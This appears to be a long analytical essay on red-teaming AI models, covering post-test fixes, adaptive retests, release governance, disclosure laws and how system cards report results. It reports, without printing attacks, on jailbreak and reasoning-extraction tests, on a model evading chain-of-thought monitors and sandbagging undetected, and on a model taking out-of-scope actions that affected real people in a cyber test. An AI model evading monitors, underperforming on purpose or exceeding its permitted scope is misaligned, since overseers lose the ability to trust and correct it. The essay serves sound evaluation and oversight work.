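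Retraining changes the model itself, so it can help on every surface, including those nobody tested. It can also make the model refuse harmless requests that resemble the attack, weaken an unrelated ability or bring back an old failure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods significantly reduced the failures, even on a benchmark the agents hadn't used in development, and largely preserved the models' general abilities.

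Each training run took about 30 minutes on one chip, which is encouraging for a team with a week to make fixes, but retraining a large commercial model takes much longer. The failures in the study also had public benchmarks already, and a newly discovered attack has none. If Model B's engineers retrain it after the final tests, the 300 failed attempts at data theft will also be results for an old checkpoint.

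A filter leaves the model unchanged, and engineers can often add one within days. However, it may block legitimate work, such as a security team's request for a port scanner, and it uses computing power on every request it checks. A later version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers used a fortieth of the computing power of a baseline design and refused only 0.05% of production traffic. For a product with ten million requests a day, that would still be 5,000 refusals a day. A filter that stops an agent halfway through a task can also leave a customer's files in a mess.

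Restricting access limits who can exploit a weakness but doesn't fix it. Before launching a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. Its response, which it describes in *Building safeguards for Claude*, included new detection methods and a way to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse. Everyone else could still use the tool, but this approach can stop an account only after it has done something suspicious.

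Restrictions usually have exemptions, which can also cause failures. The Next Web reports that, in the case of Anthropic's contractors, a flag meant for internal use switched off logging as well as blocking. Reviewers could find the affected conversations only by searching the raw transcripts. Testers should attack the exemption too, and confirm that the logs still work when someone uses it.

A delay gives engineers time but repairs nothing by itself. Customers keep using the previous model, which may have worse weaknesses, and employees may keep using the new one. Developers do sometimes hold models back. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026),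 the essay that announced the pause, still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. The stated reason for the pause was the general pace of development, so it isn't clear evidence that a single red-team finding can stop a launch.

### Replaying the old attack

Model B's engineers choose a filter that checks the whole conversation instead of one message at a time. The tester resends the original six messages to the agent on the final version, and the attack fails in all 20 sessions. But the engineers had seen those messages when they built the filter, so the result shows only that it stops this attack. A real attacker would change the wording and try again, as Anthropic's automated attacker, Anvil, does. According to 凤凰网, more than 84% of sessions in Anvil's cybersecurity tests included at least five consecutive attempts to find the limits of what the filter would allow.

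Anthropic's work on hidden reasoning shows how much the results of a replay and an adaptive test can differ. Hidden reasoning is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. A developer may conceal it partly because competitors could use it to train their own models. Researchers gave protected models tasks in mathematics, science and programming and tried to make them reveal this text. They counted a leak as substantial if it passed a set threshold for completeness.

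As newer filters replaced older ones, the share of replayed stored attacks that got through fell from 31.5% to 0.4%, but Anvil needed only about three times as many requests as before. A success rate and a request count aren't directly comparable, but anyone who saw only the replay results would think the problem had almost disappeared.

The success rate of extraction attempts in real traffic also fell, to 8.1% on Opus 5 and zero on Fable 5.1. This is good evidence that the protection improved in practice, but the rate depends on who was attacking at the time, since Anvil could still get substantial leaks from Fable 5.1. The figures may also miss attempts that nobody recognised.

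Anthropic cautions that other improvements in the same period may explain part of the fall. A month earlier, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction* that, according to the company, new defences had reduced suspected extraction by up to 99%. The two announcements may partly describe the same changes, so the second figure isn't independent confirmation of the first. A developer could isolate a filter's effect by applying it to a random half of accounts for a few days, though this would leave the other half less protected.

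Model B's team therefore adds an adaptive retest. Two testers who haven't seen the filter's design get two days and an automated attacker to find a way around it. They find a variation that works on the agent in three of 40 new sessions, or 7.5%, compared with 45% for the original attack before the fix. If sessions are independent, someone who tries ten times has about a 54% chance of succeeding at least once. The tester marks the finding as reduced.

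### A regression set of 79 sessions

Adaptive tests are slow, so Anthropic built a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. Starting from these strategies, researchers cut evaluation time from about a day to three hours. The shorter test still ranked the filter versions in the same order of strength.

This makes the library useful as a regression set, especially while engineers are choosing between possible fixes. In Model B's seven days for fixes, a team running tests around the clock could complete 56 three-hour evaluations but only seven day-long ones.

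Running the same test 56 times also makes overfitting more likely. If engineers keep whichever filter scores best on the same 79 sessions, they will gradually select for resistance to the strategies in those sessions, and some of the apparent improvement will be luck. The library may then stop ranking filters correctly, because engineers will have tuned the newest ones to it. The library also contains only strategies that have already worked, so it would miss one that failed against the old filter but works against the new one.

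Skye and Eam guarded against this problem when they had an AI agent improve another model's safety. The agent could test its work repeatedly on 338 questions, but they used a separate set of 337 only after it had committed to a final version. Model B's team could reserve a third of its regression set in the same way and add new attacks at each release. The team should also run one full adaptive test on the chosen fix before sign-off. Government testers did something similar for Anthropic, attacking several successive versions of its classifiers before deployment.

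### Who can block a release

An accurate retest is of little use if the people who see the results can't affect the launch. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for decisions about the most severe risks. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) with OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Internal experts write a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it | The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation |
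| Final decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates |
| Role of the board | Receives the decision, the report and the internal feedback | A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them |
| What staff can see | At least 200 employees get the full report, and others with regular clearance get one with minimal redactions | Employees can ask for a summary of the results and the recommendation, within limits |
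| How staff can object | Named or anonymous reports of possible breaches, with a choice of recipients | A company procedure for raising concerns |

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive is central to the final decision and has strong commercial reasons to launch. Anthropic adds a second decision-maker, the Responsible Scaling Officer, but its policy has no rule for settling disagreements between the two. If a decision relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models already pose similar risks, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must both approve the report. OpenAI's board can reverse any decision, but only if its members learn of the problem in time.

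These rules are also hard to check from outside. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, values the Risk Reports' transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

Because neither framework covers everyday harm, Model B's developer also needs its own rule. It could give its head of risk the power to block any release with an open critical finding. The chief executive could overrule the block only in writing, with a copy to the board. The red-team lead, the finding's owner and both decision-makers should see the full record. Other employees can see each finding's severity and status, but not the text of the attack.

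### Recording dissent and attaching conditions

People who disagree with a release need a place to record their reasons. In 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models together with two critical reviews, one by an internal team and one by METR. The report's team didn't accept every criticism and chose to publish without waiting for agreement. A company can therefore put objections on the record without delaying a decision. METR's later *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* went further, concluding that the February 2026 section did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

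A written objection should include the evidence that would change the objector's mind, and the decision-maker should have to reply to the objection. Staff also need a way to raise concerns without going through their manager. Under Anthropic's policy, a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer must be able to reach a board member, and the company promises that people who make reports will be protected from retaliation.

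Approval can also come with conditions, if someone can check them. A condition such as "review every blocked cyber request within 24 hours" can work if it has an owner, an end date and a consequence for failing to meet it, but "monitor closely" is too vague to enforce. A developer could commit to follow its release conditions or to track and report noteworthy departures from them, as Anthropic does for the safeguards that its Risk Reports describe.

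### Two defensible decisions for Model B

Two days before launch, the finding is still open. The new attack works on the agent in three of 40 sessions. On the chat product, the team only had time to replay the original attack, so the scope table still lists that combination as tested on the checkpoint. An outside expert estimates that the code would save a moderately skilled attacker a few days of work, but isn't sure.

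The head of risk could delay the launch and ask for retraining. Repeating the periods for fixes, retesting, drafting and sign-off would take 17 days, and the team would have to retest all three combinations on the new final version. A delay is reasonable because the failure is critical, ten tries are probably enough to exploit it, and retraining might also protect the chat product. But the retraining might not work.

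The other defensible decision is to launch without the agent's ability to run code, and to accept the remaining risk that the model will write it. This removes what made the agent more dangerous than the chat product. The approval could carry these conditions:

- Only vetted security customers can have code execution restored, and a tester confirms that logging still works for their accounts.
- The automated attacker runs against the filter every week, with some attacks that the engineers haven't seen.
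- The on-call engineer disables the agent if an attack succeeds in more than 10% of sessions or a customer uses one to cause harm.
- The approval expires after 30 days unless the head of risk renews it.

The choice depends mainly on how much the code would help an attacker who already has public tools. If the expert's estimate is right, the restricted launch is probably better, provided testers first confirm that the agent can't regain the ability to run code. That may take longer than the two days left, and if so, the launch should wait. If the code would let someone carry out an attack they couldn't have carried out before, removing code execution wouldn't be enough, and the developer should delay.

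The red-team lead might still prefer to delay in either case. If so, the record should include the lead's objection and the head of risk's reply, so that whoever reviews the approval after 30 days can compare both with what has happened since. The evidence rules out only one decision, which is to mark the finding as fixed because the original six messages no longer work.

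## What developers must publish and what they have published

Customers will learn of the critical finding about Model B only if its developer publishes it, whatever the company decides about the launch. For years, developers chose what to include in their system cards. The European Union and California now require the largest developers to disclose some information, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

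### Who owes what to whom

| Rule | Who is covered | What is due, and when | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Documented adversarial testing, since 2 August 2025 | No test results | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed it | A Model Report to the EU's AI Office by launch | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | None of its own |
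| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | A transparency report no later than deployment, since 1 January 2026 | The report, with some redactions allowed | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Large developers, under thresholds close to California's | A similar report, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

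The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce that risk. The provider records the results in technical documentation, which it gives to the AI Office on request. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of models with systemic risk since 2 August 2026.

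The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. A company that signs it writes a Safety and Security Model Report for each covered model. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days late if the company sends an interim one at launch. For every relevant evaluation, the report must include at least five samples of testers' inputs and the model's outputs, chosen at random so that developers can't pick flattering ones. The samples go to officials, so customers may never see the fullest account of a European red-team exercise. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that don't sign still have to meet the Act's duties another way.

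California's SB 53 requires more public disclosure. It covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. These developers must publish basic facts, such as intended uses and supported languages, before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They can put all of this in a system card. If they redact something, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

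The law doesn't define "substantially modified", so the company that wants to launch again makes the first judgement about whether a model qualifies, as it does under its own framework. Under a separate duty, large developers send summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

### The ban on misleading statements

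SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their published frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt, and only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty.

The ban covers a developer's statements about its red-team results only when they concern catastrophic risk. California counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, through certain causes such as a biological weapon or an autonomous cyberattack. Suppose Model B's developer is large enough to be covered and writes that its red team "found the model safe against biological misuse". Nobody tested for that harm through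 the agent or the voice mode, so the sentence could be misleading under the law. A similarly loose claim about stolen emails would probably fall outside SB 53, although ordinary consumer law might still apply.

None of these laws requires the developer to publish how many attacks its testers tried, which version they tested, or how long they spent. A large developer could comply with California's law by publishing an accurate summary that omits Model B's six untested combinations, as long as the summary doesn't imply that someone tested them.

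In an early dispute over a company's framework, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk in cybersecurity, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI had not applied. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were meant for models that could also act on their own over long periods. A ban on misleading statements about a framework is hard to enforce when the framework is vague, because each side can interpret the wording in its own favour.

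### Late and missing reports

The complaints in 2025 were simpler because they were about missing documents. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. It had told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking a safety pledge it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google answered that it was keeping its commitments.

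OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so there would be no separate card. xAI launched Grok 4 that July with no safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission, and Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card in August.

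Google and OpenAI both relied on how they labelled their models. Google's explanation is weak because a model the public can use carries the same risks whether its developer calls it experimental or final. OpenAI's is better because a model no more capable than its predecessors adds little severe risk, but it doesn't cover ordinary harm, since a weaker model can still be easier to misuse. Grok 4's tests were of no use to customers during the weeks when they had to decide whether to trust the model, because nobody outside the company could read the results.

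The American developers' record in 2026 looks better on timing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, the day the model was released. OpenAI later added two appendices, one on the related models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and one on dots, a product that runs agents continuously. It also published a separate *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for a later variant, with sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection. Under the reasoning OpenAI used for GPT-4.1, it might not have published a document for that variant at all.

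Anthropic released its newest models on 9 November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and an outside reviewer published a long commentary on their system card two days later. SB 53 may have contributed to the card's prompt publication, since it requires publication no later than deployment. But Anthropic and OpenAI often published cards at launch before the law existed, and a few examples of prompt publication don't show how the rest of the industry behaves.

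### What the audits counted

Audits can compare many developers on the same questions. The best known is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University. Its December 2025 edition scored companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14.

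That drop is a reason for concern about openness in general, but it is weak evidence about red teaming, because many of the indicators cover other subjects, such as training data, computing power and the effects of a model after release. A company could gain points by describing its data and still reveal nothing about its red teaming. The researchers also revised the indicators between editions, so part of the drop may come from indicators that are harder to meet.

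The Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 AI Safety Index graded seven companies and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm. This finding does not show whether a reader could interpret the reported results.

The Future of Life Institute also sent companies a questionnaire. In the answers, collected in *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named five outside groups that had tested its models, including METR, Apollo Research and the US and UK government institutes. OpenAI said it reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves the company to decide which findings are relevant.

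Kaur checked nine disclosures, and Feffer and colleagues studied six exercises in a 2024 paper. Both looked at red-team results themselves and found basic details missing. The samples are tiny, but a developer would normally have the missing details in its own logs, so it is more likely that developers chose not to publish them than that they lacked the data.

### The 2026 cards, field by field

Newer cards are much longer and explain some of their tests well. The table compares OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra with two Anthropic exercises, on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

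| Field | GPT-6 Astra, jailbreak tests | Opus 5.5, agent tests | Mythos 5.2, biology exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version tested | The model without production safeguards | The model without the additional production safeguards | Mythos, the configuration with more permissive safeguards |
| Testers | Attacker models, some of them kept out of training | Automated and other evaluations | Teams of people, including specialists |
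| Effort | A stated number of attempts per target | Set by each evaluation | Tasks of up to 16 hours |
| Scope | Biology, violence and cybersecurity | Coding and computer use | Two research scenarios |
| What counted | Any unsafe help within the allowed attempts | Refusing malicious requests while helping with legitimate ones | Graders' scores, including feasibility out of 10 |

The exercises in the last two columns aren't strictly red teaming, and the biology exercise measures how much a model helps people who want its help. The comparison includes these exercises because readers of a card will use all the results together to judge how dangerous the model is.

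#### Version tested

OpenAI states that its jailbreak tests leave out the classifiers and other safeguards in its products, so they measure a single layer of protection. Anthropic says the same about its agent tests of Opus 5.5. An attacker's chance of succeeding against the full product should usually be lower than these figures.

A report also has to identify the versions of any older models it uses for comparison. OpenAI warns that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures it published at launch. It also advises against comparing scores across system cards because policies, graders and data change, so by its own account two cards can't reliably show whether its models are improving.

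#### Testers and their attacks

The tests of GPT-6 Astra used a fixed set of hostile prompts that attacker models, including GPT-Red, had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Half the prompts in each test came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. This partly addresses the concern about the 0.05% figure for GPT-5.6, which came from testing the model against the same attacker used to train it.

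The comparison with older models is less informative. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of a large pool of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If testers keep only the prompts on which the older model failed, it will fail on all of them and the newer model on about 10%, although neither is safer. OpenAI acknowledges that its older models' low scores are expected for this reason.

A second test is fairer because its attackers could adapt to the model's answers over several messages and, according to OpenAI, were quite different from those used in training. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, which is more convincing evidence of a real improvement.

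#### What counts as success

For this adaptive test, OpenAI reports the share of cases in which the model avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts, which is close to what a persistent attacker would experience. In the section on prompt injection, it instead reports an average per query. By that measure, resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

Even at the new failure rate of 0.21% per query, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. At the earlier rate of 3.77%, the chance would have been about 98%.

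#### Null results

Anthropic says it has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak" for Opus 5.5. Critical is the highest of the five levels on the company's draft severity scale for cybersecurity, so the statement does not rule out jailbreaks at lower levels, though a hurried reader could take it to mean that nobody had jailbroken the model. In tests that Anthropic described two months later, its automated attacker, Anvil, succeeded at least once on each of 24 pairings of cyberattack task and model. Both statements can be true, because success on one simulated task is not necessarily a critical-severity jailbreak.

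OpenAI added a broader caution to the Astra card six days after publication: in its alignment tests, which look for behaviour the developer didn't intend, "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It would have been more useful on the first day, when most people read the card.

#### Bad news

All of these cards include results a company might have preferred to leave out. In tests over several messages, Opus 5.5 improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. As an agent, it helped with legitimate and dual-use security work more often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Both agent results appear in the executive summary.

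OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, continues the practice. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI lists falling resistance to jailbreaks among the card's highlights, and that it responded by adjusting when the two models refuse high-risk requests. He credits OpenAI for reporting this plainly and says the change solved only part of the problem. Readers of such a card need to know whether each jailbreak figure dates from before or after the adjustment.

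#### People, time and limits

Anthropic's account of the biology exercise on Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is more informative because it includes a few extra numbers. In a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. In a scenario about rare-earth elements, 14 of 16 said the same. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

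These are people's estimates of what would have happened without the model, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with teams that worked without it. Anthropic does state how many people took part, how long they had and how they fell short. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also records that teams had serious trouble with the product and its tools, which is an important limit on the result because a team with better tools might have got further.

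Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic never makes clear how high a score would have triggered the next level of precautions. The complaint is fair, because outsiders can check little about even a fully described exercise if they don't know in advance what result would have changed the decision.

### Hours are not coverage

Developers often report how much effort they put into red teaming. When OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025, it cited 5,000 hours of red teaming with partners that included the US and UK government institutes. The model's system card gives a larger total for all its campaigns, more than 9,000 hours by over 400 outside testers and experts, or roughly 22 hours each on average. The 5,000 hours and the 400 testers come from counts of different work, so combining them is a mistake.

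An average like this doesn't show how much time each person spent. Four hundred people could include 20 specialists who worked for months and 380 who each spent an afternoon. The total also doesn't show how many hours went to each harm, and the card gives detailed results mainly for violent attack planning and prompt injection.

By mid-2026, the unit for reporting testing effort had changed to GPU hours. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported more than 700,000 hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks, measured in the equivalent of Nvidia's A100 chip, or about 80 years of work for one chip. OpenAI also said it had tested the model's safeguards more intensively than for any earlier release. The search was probably valuable, because one that large should find most of the weaknesses its methods can find. But it covered only one kind of failure, and running it longer would not show whether the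 voice mode encourages self-harm.

Model B's exercise is another example, with smaller numbers. Ten testers working eight hours a day for all 16 days would put in 1,280 hours, or about 91 hours for each of 14 combinations if spread evenly. If the team had spent all 1,280 hours on fraud through the chat product, it would have tested only one of the 20 combinations and could have published the same total.

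Effort figures are useful when the team finds nothing, because a reader learns more from 91 hours of testing than from two, provided the developer lists the hours for each combination. A single total at the top of a card mostly shows how much effort the developer put in.

### Would a mistaken developer's card look different?

After Anthropic published its system card for Claude 4 in 2025, a critic argued that if a company released a deceptive model while wrongly believing it had checked the model properly, its system card might look a lot like Anthropic's. Better reporting fields don't answer this objection.

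The argument is that if a company runs the same evaluations on successive checkpoints and adjusts the training until the model passes most of them, the model it releases will pass whether it is safe or has merely learned to behave well in those tests. In Kaur's terms for red-team results, a clean card would then have a likelihood ratio close to 1. People who had worked on the assessment objected that they hadn't trained the model against it in this way, and that a deceptive model would probably have made a revealing mistake at an earlier checkpoint. They also said they had never intended the assessment as proof of safety.

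When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. The UK AI Security Institute later gave the model a cybersecurity challenge that required retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the permitted scope that affected real people and organisations.

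The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the cyber safeguards, so the rate of nine in 43, or 21%, doesn't apply to ordinary customers. The incident also doesn't prove that Anthropic's assessment was wrong about the situations it covered. It does support the core of the objection, because a sincere developer published a reassuring summary that was compatible with serious misbehaviour in a setting that outsiders tried within weeks.

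The Astra card reports tests of whether OpenAI would notice a misbehaving model, which is evidence the Claude 4 critic would have wanted. OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. The model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. A mistaken developer that had never checked its monitors couldn't have written that passage, so the card differs in this respect from the one in the objection.

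In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as better alignment, and it may be, but Astra is also less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning. If the monitors relied on that reasoning, they could have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. For example, if they caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if the two models were equally misaligned. OpenAI found that Astra evaded monitoring mostly when told to, so an effect this large is less likely in ordinary tasks, but a smaller one is still possible.

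The problem grew with the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra. It scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests, but it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and was better at evading the monitors in some of the tests. Its scores are therefore weaker evidence than its predecessor's, and a reader who saw only the two sets of scores could not tell. Mowshowitz concludes that equal scores under these conditions mean OpenAI is losing ground. That goes a little too far, since a model can recognise a test and still behave the same way outside it.

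## Writing a summary that claims no more than was tested

Model B's developer has three days to turn thousands of transcripts into a page or two that customers can follow. The writer has to leave out almost everything, and can easily keep the conclusions but drop the conditions under which they hold. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking what the experiment measured and what claims that supports, two questions that young scientists learn to ask about a paper.

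One of Batalis's examples is a test of whether a model can find errors added to published laboratory protocols. A good score isn't direct evidence that the model could help a user whose own experiment has failed, although the two skills may overlap. Even if the test is sound, the broader claim needs its own evidence. Similarly, 300 failed attempts to steal email provide little evidence about whether the same model would help with fraud.

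### What the summary needs

| Field | What to state | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Which version each result comes from, when the team tested it, and whether customers get that version | Readers apply a checkpoint's results to the released model |
| Safeguards | Which safeguards were on during each test | Readers take a result for the bare model as a result for the product, or the reverse |
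| Testers | Who attacked, who employs them and who could edit their findings | Readers assume that outsiders checked the model |
| Access and effort | What testers could see and use, and their hours for each combination | A quick look passes for a long search |
| Scope and exclusions | The whole list of harms and surfaces, including what nobody tested | Readers take silence for a clean result |
| Definition of success | What counted as a success, and who graded it | Partial help disappears from the results |
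| Counts with uncertainty | Successes, attempts and targets, with a range or an upper bound | A small sample looks like a precise rate |
| Unresolved findings | How many remain at each severity, and how often the attacks still work | "Addressed" passes for "fixed" |
| Changes after testing | Later changes to the model, safeguards or access, and what the team retested | The results describe a product that nobody can buy |

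Most of these fields take a sentence or two, because the team should already have the information in its log. Independence takes more care, since the words "internal" and "external" don't show who could change the text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work at METR, handle this well in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They begin by stating that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. They add that Anthropic made no redactions, that they changed some wording but no conclusions after its feedback, and that they saw only the company's internal report. They also call their review relatively lightweight. An internal red team could say just as plainly that it tested a combination for only one afternoon.

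The last field should also state how many earlier checkpoints failed the final test and whether engineers used those failures to train the next one. A developer may have adjusted the model until it passed, as nostalgebraist suspected with Claude 4, so a pass by the final version is more informative if readers know this history.

### Three sets of advice

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting evaluations in system cards. It has 28 criteria, most with a minimum requirement and a fuller one. For example, a developer must at least state whether it tested the version it deployed. If it tested only other versions, full credit requires an estimate of how much their capabilities differ from the deployed model's. A developer must also state whether anyone tried to get past the safeguards, and full credit requires some account of how hard they tried,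 such as the hours they spent.

Canada's advice comes from a series by the international network of government AI institutes. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* covers every kind of evaluation, so it is less exact. It recommends that evaluators explain a test's purpose and method, the system and its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflict of interest.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. It explains that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, the company means that the model scored better on a particular set of evaluations. A system card would be more accurate if it used that longer wording.

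| | STREAM | Canada's advice | Anthropic's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Benchmarks of chemical and biological capability | Evaluations of any kind | Evaluations of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm |
| Main demand | Enough detail for an outsider to judge the evidence | Enough detail to interpret and use the result, with dangerous details withheld | A sound evaluation behind each claim |
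| Form | A checklist that outsiders can score | Principles that evaluators adapt | Advice from the company's own experience |

The first conflict is over what counts as a good result. STREAM covers capability evaluations, where a refusal can spoil the measurement by hiding what the model can do. Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a test of whether the model did the right thing, so the same refusal would count as a success if the request was dangerous. A summary that includes both kinds of result has to label them, or a reader may take a low capability score as evidence of strong safeguards.

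They also differ on where the information should go. Under STREAM, a detail counts only if it appears in the system card, even if the developer has published it elsewhere. AAIMES Network prefers separate levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. STREAM also allows a developer to omit sensitive details, but only if an independent party sees them and the card includes a statement from that party. The Canadian advice recommends sharing such details with trusted parties but doesn't ask them to confirm anything in public. For a critical finding, STREAM's rule is better, because without that statement a customer can't tell whether anyone outside the company has seen the evidence.

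Both call for some measure of uncertainty, but their examples measure different things. In the Canadian example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. That interval is the range to expect on a different set of similar questions, so a rival that scores 87 may not be better. STREAM's example runs one benchmark ten times, which mostly shows how much a model's score varies on the same questions. Similarly, repeating one attack 20 times shows a red team how reliably that attack works, but the team has to try new attacks to learn how the model handles similar ones. A summary should state which of these its interval describes.

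Neither approach was written mainly for red teams. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of their criteria to matter for red teaming but warn that meeting them would not be sufficient. The standard has no criterion for reporting how many distinct attack ideas the testers tried or which findings remain open. It also covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could score well with a full account of a bad test.

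The standard shows how much developers were leaving out. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to three system cards from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one card partly met 16 of the 23 criteria assessed, which is encouraging because a developer could fill many of the gaps by copying what a competitor already publishes. No card met the other seven. For instance, none stated what result would have proved its conclusions wrong. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM. The cards came out before the standard did, so the gaps show where developers could improve and don't mean that they broke a promise.

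### Claims from weakest to strongest

A red-team result can support several claims, and each claim further down this table depends on more situations that nobody tested.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Does Model B's exercise support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "This failure occurred" | A reproduced failure on a named version | Yes, for the attack that worked on the agent in 3 of 40 sessions |
| "We did not find this failure under these conditions" | A record of the attempts, and a reason to think that testers would have recognised a success | Yes, for email theft through the agent |
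| "The success rate is below this bound for attacks like these" | The same record, plus the number of independent attempts and the grader's error rate | Yes, but the bound depends on how independent the 300 attempts were |
| "This version resists these attacks better than the last one" | The same attacks, effort and graders for both versions, and a difference too large to put down to chance | No, because 3 successes in 300 and none in 300 are too close |
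| "Serious harm is unlikely" | Test results, plus evidence about attackers, monitoring and what people could do with the output | No |
| "The system is safe" | An agreed limit on acceptable harm, and evidence for every important harm, surface and condition of use | No |

A claim that nothing was found should state the conditions of the search, as Anthropic's search for security incidents shows. The first search found three incidents and missed a fourth. "We found three incidents in a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts" was still true when the fourth came to light, but "there were only three incidents" would have been false.

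The wider search that followed is better evidence, partly because of its size and partly because it found all four known incidents again, which shows that it could recognise incidents of that kind. But Anthropic had Claude review only the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2% of the total) that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access, so the search could have missed an incident that left none of those signs. A red team that plants known successes among its transcripts should likewise report how many its graders caught.

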